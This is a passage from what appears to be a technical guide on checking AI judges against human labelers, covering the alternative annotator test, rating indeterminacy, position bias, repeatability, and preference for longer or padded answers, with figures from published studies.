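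*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes this problem in three sets of software-engineering tasks. For one question about messages that explain code changes, GPT-4 seemed to beat people on contested items, but its lead shrank when the researchers scored a held-out person against the same pooled ratings. GPT-4's lead survived that correction in a code-summary task, but selecting items by how much the raters disagreed may have produced it, since a human judge showed a similar gap under the same selection. Across all items, the best judges scored below the matched human score.

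The alternative annotator test builds a matched comparison into the decision about replacement. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three human labelers and 50 to 100 items. For preference labels, the test works as follows:

1. Set one labeler aside. On each pair, calculate what share of the remaining labelers agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as that person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Equal shares count for both.
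3. Subtract an allowance, written ε, from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for each labeler, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the labelers.

Suppose the judge and one labeler are each compared with the other labelers on 100 pairs. The judge agrees with the others better on 12 pairs, the labeler does on 15, and the two do equally well on 73. Each score is the share of pairs on which one does at least as well as the other, so the judge scores 0.85 and the labeler 0.88. The test then subtracts an allowance from the labeler's score. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labelers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge passes easily with an allowance of 0.2, but with 0.1 its lead over the reduced score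 is not statistically significant, so the same results would justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker.

The larger allowance reflects the higher price of experts, but it also means that passing doesn't show the judge is as good as the labeler. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough data, a judge can pass even if the share of pairs on which it does worse than the labeler is 15 percentage points larger than the share on which it does better. A team that needs the judge to be as good as its labelers should set the allowance to zero and expect to label more pairs.

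Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. None passed on the MT-Bench set, although GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77 percent of comparisons. The set averages only about two expert labels per item, so removing one person often leaves just one other to compare with. This makes the test hard to pass, because disagreement among the remaining labelers makes the results noisy. A failure can mean that the judge is poor, the labelers are careless, or the rule is vague.

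Results also varied by rule within a single dataset, so a judge that passes overall could still be a bad replacement on the rule that matters most. When models rated images of skin lesions, they all passed on features involving color but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. When they rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to LGBTQ+ teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten criteria.

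The original test suits projects in which the same people label every item, which is rare in large labeling operations. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to data in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the judge's. The judge passes if the labels agree with each other about as well as they did when all of them were human. About 100 items were often enough, and the judges passed in roughly half of the real-world cases.

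### When a pair has more than one defensible label

All these tests treat each label as a rater's full opinion. But a rater who must choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" may think both are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and distinguishes it from disagreement between people who are each sure of a different answer.

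Suppose 40 percent of raters label a comment toxic and 60 percent label it not toxic. If 30 percent of those who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", then 58 percent of all raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. If none of them would, the figure stays at 40 percent. A moderator who removes every comment for which at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label would remove this one in the first case and keep it in the second. The forced choices are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which case applies.

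People and judges can also handle unclear cases differently. A judge might label them "toxic" while people label them "not toxic", so their labels conflict even when they agree on which labels are reasonable. Their labels may also match when they disagree about which labels are reasonable, in ways that affect a moderator's decision.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model both for a single label and for every label that could reasonably apply. The models differed widely. In one task about the fluency of summaries, models that chose the negative label also accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

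These differences changed which judge looked best. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when the labels were forced choices. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and decisions based on Claude's ratings were 30 percent less consistent with people's. But the human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues used the range they had seen in the models to simulate how many people would have accepted another label. The experiment shows that a developer could pick the wrong judge, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

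Fixing this takes fairly little work. Teams can give raters a "tie" or "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it. If a team already has forced-choice labels, it can ask raters for both kinds of answer on a small sample. In the simulations, about 100 items were enough to correct most of the problem. If that isn't possible, the team can compare the full spread of human and AI labels on each item, which usually worked better than comparing only the most common label.

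### People and judges applying the same rubric

Few studies give people and AI judges the same written rules and also report how well the people agreed with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence, does both. Two people checked each of 180 chatbot responses, 20 for each of nine rules, against its rule, using the same rubric text as the judges.

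| Rule | People with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 with people | Gemini 3.1 Pro with people | GPT-5.4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |
| No unsolicited flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| No tactics to prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| No claims to have emotions | 85.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| No imitation of human speech habits | 75.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |

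Cohen's kappa was 0.73 between people, and 0.65, 0.59 and 0.44 between people and the three judges. GPT-5.4 agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with each other. The difference for Claude Opus 4.6 is small enough to be due to chance.

The results for individual rules are less certain because each human figure is based on only 20 responses. With so few, an observed rate of 90 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 70 to 97 percent. Still, all three judges did at least 20 points worse than people on flattery. Huang and colleagues consider flattery the hardest judgment in their rubric to automate, because the rater has to decide whether praise exceeds what the user's message deserves.

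The mix of rules also affects the overall agreement rate. In an earlier check on 90 responses, where some rules appeared only a few times, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 81.1 percent of the time. When every rule appeared equally often, agreement was 71.7 percent. A developer should weight each rule by how often it will come up in the real labeling work.

Judges can also apply the same criteria more strictly than people do. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and had 25 machine-learning experts check the plans against rubrics. The experts were lenient and accepted an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. They marked 79.8 percent of the items as satisfied for the trained model and 73.8 percent for the original model.

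In a separate test, a jury of three AI models graded the same trained model much more harshly, marking only 35.7 percent of items as satisfied on computer-science goals from recent preprints. The research goals were different, and the jury had to fail any item where the plan broke one of seven general guidelines, so the judges' own standards explain only part of the gap. When the jury used the guidelines from the human study, its majority verdict had a kappa of 0.297 with the human consensus.

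A difference in strictness alone can produce a kappa that low. Suppose experts pass 80 percent of items and a judge passes 36 percent, all of which the experts also pass. The two never contradict each other about which items are better, but they agree on only 56 percent of verdicts, and their kappa is 0.25. It helps to compare pass rates before concluding that the judge is poor at telling good items from bad ones. Strictness matters less when the judge compares two answers, because it applies the same standard to both.

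Goel and colleagues argue that their automated grading is noisy on individual plans but useful in aggregate. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70 percent of the time. When AI judges compared the two models' plans on machine-learning goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's 80 percent of the time, GPT-5 62 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 52 percent. Their average of about 65 percent is near the experts' figure, but a team using Claude alone might have concluded that the training barely helped.

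### When the human labels are wrong

Agreement with human labelers becomes a less reliable measure of a judge as the judge improves, because the labelers make mistakes too. If labelers are right on 84 percent of pairs, a judge that matches 90 percent of their labels must repeat their mistakes on at least 6 percent of all pairs. Once agreement exceeds the labelers' accuracy, any further increase raises that minimum.

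The alternative annotator test has the same limitation. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels like these, the judge that does best on their test always gives the majority's answer. If most labelers prefer a fluent answer with a false date, a judge that rejects it because of the date loses points.

Comparing judges with human preference labels can also miss progress. Between GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5.4 in 2026, the kappa of OpenAI's models rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench, where they record experts' preferences. The MT-Bench result can't show whether newer models are no better at predicting taste or the experts' labels are too noisy to reveal an improvement.

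Expert review can estimate how often the judge and the labelers are each wrong. Suppose they agree on 760 of 1,000 pairs and differ on 240. Experts review the 240 without knowing who chose which answer, and side with the judge on 140 and the labelers on 100. They also review 200 of the 760 pairs on which the judge and labelers agreed, and find that both were wrong on 20. At that rate, both were wrong on about 76 of the 760. The labelers were then wrong on about 216 pairs in total (140 + 76) and the judge on about 176 (100 + 76).

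Those numbers show the effect of replacing the labelers much more clearly than the 76 percent agreement rate does. The judge avoided 140 of the labelers' mistakes, repeated about 76 and made 100 new ones. A team could sort each group by type to see whether the new mistakes cluster around one rule or one kind of answer. Confident wording may mislead experts too, so the review should include some of the planted-error pairs described in the previous section.

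## Repeating and reversing comparisons to test consistency and position bias

A developer who calls an AI judge "consistent" could mean that it gives the same label when it sees the same comparison again, that it picks the same answer when the two answers swap places, or that it reads a written rule the same way from case to case. A judge can do well at one of these and badly at another. Repeating or reversing a comparison requires no human labels and no correct answers, so a developer can run both tests on any set of pairs. (A later section covers the reading of rules.)

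### How steady people are

Researchers have published very little on how often paid labelers give the same preference label when they see the same comparison again. The agreement rates from InstructGPT, Sparrow and OpenAI's summarization work are all between different people.

The closest comparison between a human and an AI labeler comes from news classification. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one human annotator and GPT-4o each labeled the same articles by topic twice, with the same instructions and without seeing their earlier labels. Agreement between the two rounds, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.80 for the human and 0.93 for GPT-4o.

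In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Shvets proposes using this pattern to detect contamination, because supposedly human labels that hardly change between rounds look more like a model's. That might help catch contractors who copy from a chatbot.

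Each study relies on a single person, and neither task involves choosing the better of two answers. The time between rounds also matters, because people may remember their choices after ten minutes, and their standards may change over several months.

There is somewhat more evidence on whether answer order affects people. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbot answers in ten Indian languages and showed a tenth of the pairs again with the answers reversed. On average, both the human annotators and GPT-4 kept the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time. However, each human verdict was the majority vote of three people, which is steadier than one person's choice.

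Crowdworkers looked less steady in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023). They chose the answer in the same position in both orders on 20 percent of pairs, compared with 32 percent for Vicuna, a small early chatbot. These figures count only the position each rater favored more. Random guessing would produce a rate of 25 percent for each position, so the crowdworkers' 20 percent could reflect carelessness more than a preference for one position.

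*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that labels Nvidia bought from Scale AI slightly favored the second answer, which won in 41.6 percent of tasks, compared with 36.5 percent for the first. The researchers suggest that people may remember the later answer better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. They did not reverse the pairs, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

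### What AI judges gain in repeatability

Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the software could not return a stored verdict. Repeatability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. For a judge that chooses each of two labels about equally often, this means that two runs agree on about 97 percent of pairs on MT-Bench and 96 percent on JudgeBench. GLM-5 had the lowest repeatability, 0.840 on JudgeBench, which corresponds to about 92 percent agreement.

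Replacing people with an AI judge therefore probably removes much of the random variation in labels, though the evidence on human consistency is limited. It also makes majority voting less useful. A majority of three human labels agreed with OpenAI's researchers more often than a single label did, because different people made different mistakes, whereas three runs of a judge at temperature 0 will usually repeat the same mistake.

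A judge's choices may also change over time. Norman and colleagues collected their data within five weeks and warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without notice. A developer who labels data over several months should regularly rerun a fixed set of pairs to detect such changes.

### Sampling at higher temperatures

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model picks the most probable token, and at 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In earlier research that Norman and colleagues cite, judges gave the same verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1.

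If a judge's repeated verdicts match 70 percent of the time at temperature 1, the earlier formula for agreement between two labelers implies that it gives its favored answer a probability of about 0.82. At temperature 0, it would pick that answer every time, but so would a judge that gave its favored answer a probability of only 0.55, so high repeatability at temperature 0 can hide a lot of uncertainty.

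Ratings of single answers vary more than choices between two. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate each answer ten times at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent rating 70 to 80 percent of the time, and others only 40 to 50 percent. Some variation is natural on a scale with five or ten values, but the ratings were also clustered near the top. On a ten-point scale, the most consistent judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8, so a change of one point could reverse a ranking.

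*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found low reliability when judges scored the same text repeatedly under identical settings. Newer, larger models such as Qwen 3 were more consistent than Llama 3.1 but still often fell below the usual thresholds for reliable measurement.

Averaging several runs helps. For *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 space-mission strategies five times each at its default settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single score was 0.748, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of k scores from the reliability r of one:

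kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five scores this gives 0.937, which is what the researchers found. The average is steadier than a single score, but it keeps any error that all five share.

Girrbach and colleagues avoid sampling by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 8 and 0.4 to a 7, the score is always 7.6. On pairs with a known preference, these scores were at least as accurate as ordinary ratings, and up to five percentage points more accurate on average. The method requires token probabilities, which most providers in Norman and colleagues' audit did not offer. Developers using those providers have to pay for repeated samples.

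### Two ways to measure position bias

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the same answer both times on 80 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 15, and whichever comes second on 5. Its *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, is 20 percent. The judge picks the first answer in 110 of its 200 verdicts, or 55 percent, which is 5 percentage points above an even split.

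If the 20 changed pairs had split evenly between the positions, the lean would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 20 percent. A small lean therefore doesn't mean order has little effect. Some verdicts also change by chance, so a flip rate should be compared with how often verdicts change when the order stays the same.

Another method is to show the judge two identical answers and see which it picks. Soumik (2026) tested five models this way in *Judging the Judges* and found that the two positions' win rates differed by at most 0.04. But a judge that recognizes identical answers can call a tie, and it may still favor one position when two answers differ but are hard to rank. Soumik therefore distinguishes position bias, the preference on identical pairs, from position sensitivity, the tendency to reverse a verdict when the order changes.

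### From the first judges to those of 2026

Position bias was severe in many early judges. Koo and colleagues tested 16 models, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. Baize chose whichever answer came second both times on 95 percent of pairs, and Falcon chose whichever came first both times on 74 percent. GPT-4 chose the first both times on 17 percent of pairs and the second both times on 6 percent.

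Lee and colleagues found more position bias in smaller judges. The largest of their three PaLM 2 models picked the same position in both orders on 18 percent of summary pairs, the next largest on 21 percent and the smallest on 56 percent. In those cases, the largest model chose the first position 94 percent of the time, while the smallest chose the second 99 percent of the time. A correction for one judge could therefore make another more biased.

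Larger judge models did not always show less position bias. An unbiased judge would choose the first of two summaries half the time. In *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023), the 3-billion-parameter version of Google's FlanT5 chose the first summary in 37 to 47 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion and prompt, while a larger version chose it in only 13 to 26 percent.

By 2026, position bias varied widely among judges. Norman and colleagues report values on MT-Bench from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. The table shows some of the judges given both the repeat and reversal tests.

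| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Reported position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
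| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the first position's share of wins and 0.5, the same measure as the lean in the example above. By this definition, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate unless the judge calls many ties. Qwen's flip rate is 18.9 percent, so its bias should be at most about 0.095, but the reported value is 0.192. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed this limit. The reported values may be on a doubled scale, or ties may have affected the count. The ranking of judges is probably still informative, but the flip rates are easier to interpret.

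Minimax M2.7 shows why a developer needs both measures. Its reported bias is about a tenth of Qwen's, but it changed nearly as many verdicts when the answers swapped places. Some of those changes were random, since it also changed its verdict on roughly 6 percent of pairs when the order stayed the same.

Order matters more when the judge has trouble telling which answer is better. The average flip rate rose from 9.9 percent on MT-Bench to 17.3 percent on JudgeBench, and Llama's more than tripled. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest judges on JudgeBench, had lower flip rates there than on MT-Bench. This fits Lee and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models judge by content, so position affects their choices less.

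A model's position bias can also vary greatly between tasks. GPT-4o's reported bias on MT-Bench was only 0.045, but in *EduBench* (2025), which compares answers to educational tasks, it picked the first answer three to seven times as often as the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected 908 verdicts. On 794 of those pairs it chose the summary shown second both times, and on only one did it choose the summary shown first both times. Developers can use published bias figures to shortlist judges, but the final test has to use the actual prompt and the kind of pairs the judge will label.

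### A judge that is steady and wrong

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the audit, at 0.992 on MT-Bench. If it rarely called ties, two runs in the same order would have disagreed on only about 4 of 1,000 pairs. Reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict on 189 of 1,000, so position affected its verdicts as consistently as content did.

JudgeBench makes it possible to estimate how many errors position bias causes, because each pair has a correct answer. Qwen's verdict changed with the order of the answers on 36.7 percent of pairs. If it chose an answer each time, one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs was wrong, so order alone would make about 18 percent of its verdicts wrong. Qwen disagreed with the correct label on 35.5 percent of pairs, so position may account for about half of its errors.

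Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox. A judge that always chose the first answer would score perfectly on repeatability, but its choices would contain no information about quality. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who measures repeatability above 0.95 also check that position bias is below 0.10. That check would catch Qwen, but a limit on the flip rate would also catch judges like Minimax.

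People could also show position bias, but the limited evidence suggests that few show it as strongly as Qwen. In Watts and colleagues' project, human verdicts stayed the same after reversal more than 90 percent of the time, close to the average for the 2026 judges on MT-Bench. Replacing human labelers with a typical recent AI judge may therefore change order effects little, but a poorly chosen judge could make them much worse.

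### Swap-and-average on one pair

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and combine the results. In the earlier wifi question, answer A is a stock refusal and B explains its reasons. Suppose the judge would give B a probability of 0.70 if position had no effect, which is 0.85 in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose also that coming first adds 1.5 to an answer's log-odds.

1. With B first, its log-odds are 0.85 + 1.5 = 2.35, a probability of 0.91.
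2. With B second, they are 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, a probability of 0.34.
3. The average of the two probabilities is 0.63.

One run greatly overstates the preference for B, and the other picks the wrong winner. Averaging the two probabilities makes B the winner again, but gives 0.63 instead of 0.70. A reward model trained on 0.63 learns a gap of about 0.5 points between the answers instead of 0.85. If the developer averages the log-odds instead, the two position bonuses cancel and the result is 0.70, provided the bonus is equally strong in both orders.

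Many judges return only a verdict, without probabilities. With only a verdict, this judge would choose whichever answer came first, and the usual rule turns that disagreement between the two orders into a tie. With a position bonus of 1.5, the rule turns every preference weaker than 0.82 into a tie. The developer then can't tell whether the two answers are equally good or the judge had a preference too weak to overcome the order.

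Swapping the order of two responses has no effect on errors that don't depend on order. If the judge prefers response A because of its confident tone, it will prefer A in both runs, and that agreement will make the label look more trustworthy than it is.

Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls. With 2,000 calls, a developer could judge 1,000 pairs in both orders or 2,000 pairs once each, with the answers in random order. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the first option gives about 900 decided pairs and 100 ties. The second gives 2,000 labels, of which about 200 depend on the order and perhaps 100 are wrong.

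Random order may be the better choice for training a reward model, which scores each answer separately, without using its position. The judge's position errors then act as random noise, which a large dataset can mostly average out. But the order has to be random, because if a new model's answer always comes first, a judge biased toward the first position will favor that model throughout the data. RewardBench's standard loading code has a similar flaw, since it puts every chosen answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100 percent, so Norman and colleagues had to randomize the positions.

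### Other remedies tested in 2026

Soumik tested several remedies on five judges, using 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Each cell in the table gives the percentage agreement with the reference labels, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar. "Swap" judges each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. "Reasoning" asks for a step-by-step analysis in a single run. "Combined" uses both, plus a rubric with five criteria.

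| Judge | No remedy | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

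Swapping raised agreement slightly on MT-Bench but lowered it for every judge on LLMBar. Soumik concludes that the tie rule discards correct verdicts and advises against swapping on data of this kind.

The scoring exaggerates the harm, however. A tie is never the correct answer in LLMBar, so every tie counts as an error. Suppose order determines a judge's verdict on 20 of 100 pairs. In a single run, the judge gets about 10 of those right by luck. Swapping turns all 20 into ties, so agreement falls by 10 points even though the judge is no worse at telling the answers apart. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's fall of 11.1 points implies ties on about 22 percent of pairs. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs would then be about 80 percent, up from 73.4 percent. A developer who drops ties before training would get fewer labels but more accurate ones.

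MT-Bench has the opposite effect. Its human labels include ties, so a judge can gain agreement by calling more of them.

Reasoning is a promising alternative because it needs only one run, though it produces more text. It raised or maintained agreement for all five judges on both benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 13 points on LLMBar. It also reduces the number of ties that swapping produces. Swapping produced ties on 32.8 percent of Claude's pairs with the plain prompt, but on only 12.5 percent with reasoning and the rubric. Most of the gains for other judges were small. After Soumik corrected for testing 20 combinations on each benchmark, the only gains that remained significant were Claude's from reasoning on both benchmarks, and Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from the combined method on MT-Bench.

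In Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiments, reasoning pushed the judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1. Averaging two such runs gives a training label near 0, 0.5 or 1, much like the tie rule.

Researchers can also estimate the position effect statistically and subtract it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) estimates the position effect and the quality of each answer together, and examines when the data are enough to separate a judge's biases from quality. For example, if one model's answers always come first, a high win rate could reflect either better answers or a bias toward the first answer. Showing some pairs in both orders separates the two. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect first, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the corrected results with people's preferences.

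These corrections help most when the judge is seriously biased. In *LCES* (2025), an essay-scoring project, reversing the order changed 51.4 percent of Mistral-7B's verdicts on one dataset. Correcting for position raised its agreement with human scores from 0.510 to 0.536, measured by weighted kappa. For GPT-4o-mini, the correction lowered agreement slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658. Mistral was still not a good judge after the correction, and choosing GPT-4o-mini instead would have helped far more.

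*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending a pair to human reviewers, instead of calling a tie, when the verdict changes with the order. At the average flip rates in Norman and colleagues' audit, reviewers would get about 100 of every 1,000 pairs on MT-Bench and 170 on JudgeBench. These would include many of the pairs that were hardest for the judge, but none of those it got wrong in both orders.

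### Running both tests together

A developer can test repeatability and position bias on the same 200 pairs by running each pair twice in its original order and twice in reverse. The runs should use the production prompt and temperature, with caching off. Verdict changes between runs in the same order estimate random variation, and any additional changes after reversal come from position. With 200 pairs, a flip rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

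Human labelers can take nearly the same test. After a few weeks, the developer could mix some earlier pairs into their work, half of them in reverse order, and compare each person's new labels with the old ones. This would cost little and provide the human baseline that published research mostly lacks.

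## Testing for a preference for length and style

Reversing the order of two answers can't reveal that a judge always picks the longer one. Human labelers also tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer has to find out whether the AI judge prefers them more strongly than the labelers did, and whether that preference is a mistake.

### Human labels and the gains from RLHF

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the longer of two answers won in existing preference data. The longer answer won 55.7 percent of the time in WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which people compared long answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6 percent of the time on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the label records which answer got more upvotes.

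A reward model trained on the WebGPT labels magnified this small preference for longer answers. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. Reinforcement learning with that reward model then raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens.

To see how much of the improvement came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2 percent of the WebGPT gain remained, compared with 53 percent of the gain on Stack Exchange questions. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a variant that kept the model closer to its starting point, 15 percent of the gain remained.

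Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored each answer only by how close its length came to a target. On WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. AI evaluators made these comparisons and may favor length, but length alone doesn't explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 percent of the time, even though these answers were longer on average than those of the model trained on length. Training for length must have also changed the answers in some other way that the evaluators preferred.

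### When the longer answer deserves to win

A judge can be right to prefer a longer answer, for example when it explains two more correct steps. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that separated the information in an answer from its other qualities and concluded that longer answers are preferred mainly because they contain more information. It also describes research in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones, so a judge that rewards useful detail can still overvalue length.

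How much length should count also depends on the task. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, examined 50,013 pairs from 17 sources. The wordier answer tended to be preferred in one source, Nectar, and rejected in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favors detail regardless of the task could look accurate on Nectar and biased on PPE Best-of-K.

Having people and judges compare the same pairs removes part of this difficulty, because both see the same content. *PRIMEAPE* did this in seven languages. People favored the longer answer in 60.2 percent of comparisons, and the twelve judges favored it in 64.9 percent on average. The gap between judge and people was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the weakest judges favored longer answers slightly less than people did.

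In English, people favored the longer answer overall in 60.9 percent of comparisons and the judges in about 68 percent. *PRIMEAPE* appears to count a tie as half a vote for each answer, which pulls people's figure toward 50 percent more than the judges', because people call far more ties. Leaving out people's ties, about 14 percent of pairs, raises their figure to about 63 percent, so most of the gap remains.

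The gap comes from pairs with large differences in length. When the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, judges and people chose the longer one as better overall about equally often. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

On this evidence, most of these judges favored longer answers more strongly than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B came close to matching people's preference. But the result depends on the language. In Hindi, people favored longer answers 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the judges did. In English, GPT-5 favored them less than people did, but in Spanish it favored them more. One annotator labeled each pair and another person reviewed it, so individual taste may explain some of the differences between languages.

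A stronger preference than people's isn't necessarily an error. A judge might notice useful details that a hurried labeler skips, although *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. The judges' behavior on ties is harder to defend. When people called a tie and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model tested also tended to favor the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equal. A developer who replaces people with such a judge turns many ties into training labels that favor length.

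### Padding an answer without adding content

A more direct test keeps the content the same and changes only the length. Soumik had a language model write 50 short answers and an expanded version of each that elaborated but added no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The score is the share of pairs where a judge picks the longer answer minus the share where it picks the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always picks the longer one.

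With a plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for brevity. With only 50 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly 0.25 either way. The preference for length is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference.

Soumik also tested whether the judges favor longer answers when the extra length is useful. He cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length and asked the judges to compare each cut version with the full one. They chose the full answer 88 to 100 percent of the time. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore reward both completeness and padding, while Claude and GPT-4o reward completeness but show no clear preference for padding.

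That distinction depended on the prompt. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a rubric and judging both orders raised Claude's score to +0.14. As the previous section described, reasoning also improved Claude's agreement with reference labels, so the same prompt change can increase both accuracy and the preference for length.

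In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be expanded was shorter than the original, so preferring the longer answer in those pairs did not mean preferring padding. The pairs also have no human labels. An extra example or a gentler explanation adds no facts but may still help a reader, so people might have preferred some of the expanded answers. Without those labels, the test can show that a judge prefers padding but not whether it inherited or amplified that preference.

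*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) ran a similar test on five models that judge answers about images. The test paired each answer with a wordier version with the same meaning. Added words swayed the judges more than changing the order of the answers did, and some judges strongly favored the wordier version. This test did not compare the judges with humans either.

Researchers can test for length bias without writing padded answers if a dataset has known correct answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time when the correct answer is longer and 70 percent when it is shorter has a bias of 20 points. Some of that gap could come from one group of pairs being harder to judge, which a human baseline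 on the same pairs would reveal.

### Subtracting length with a regression

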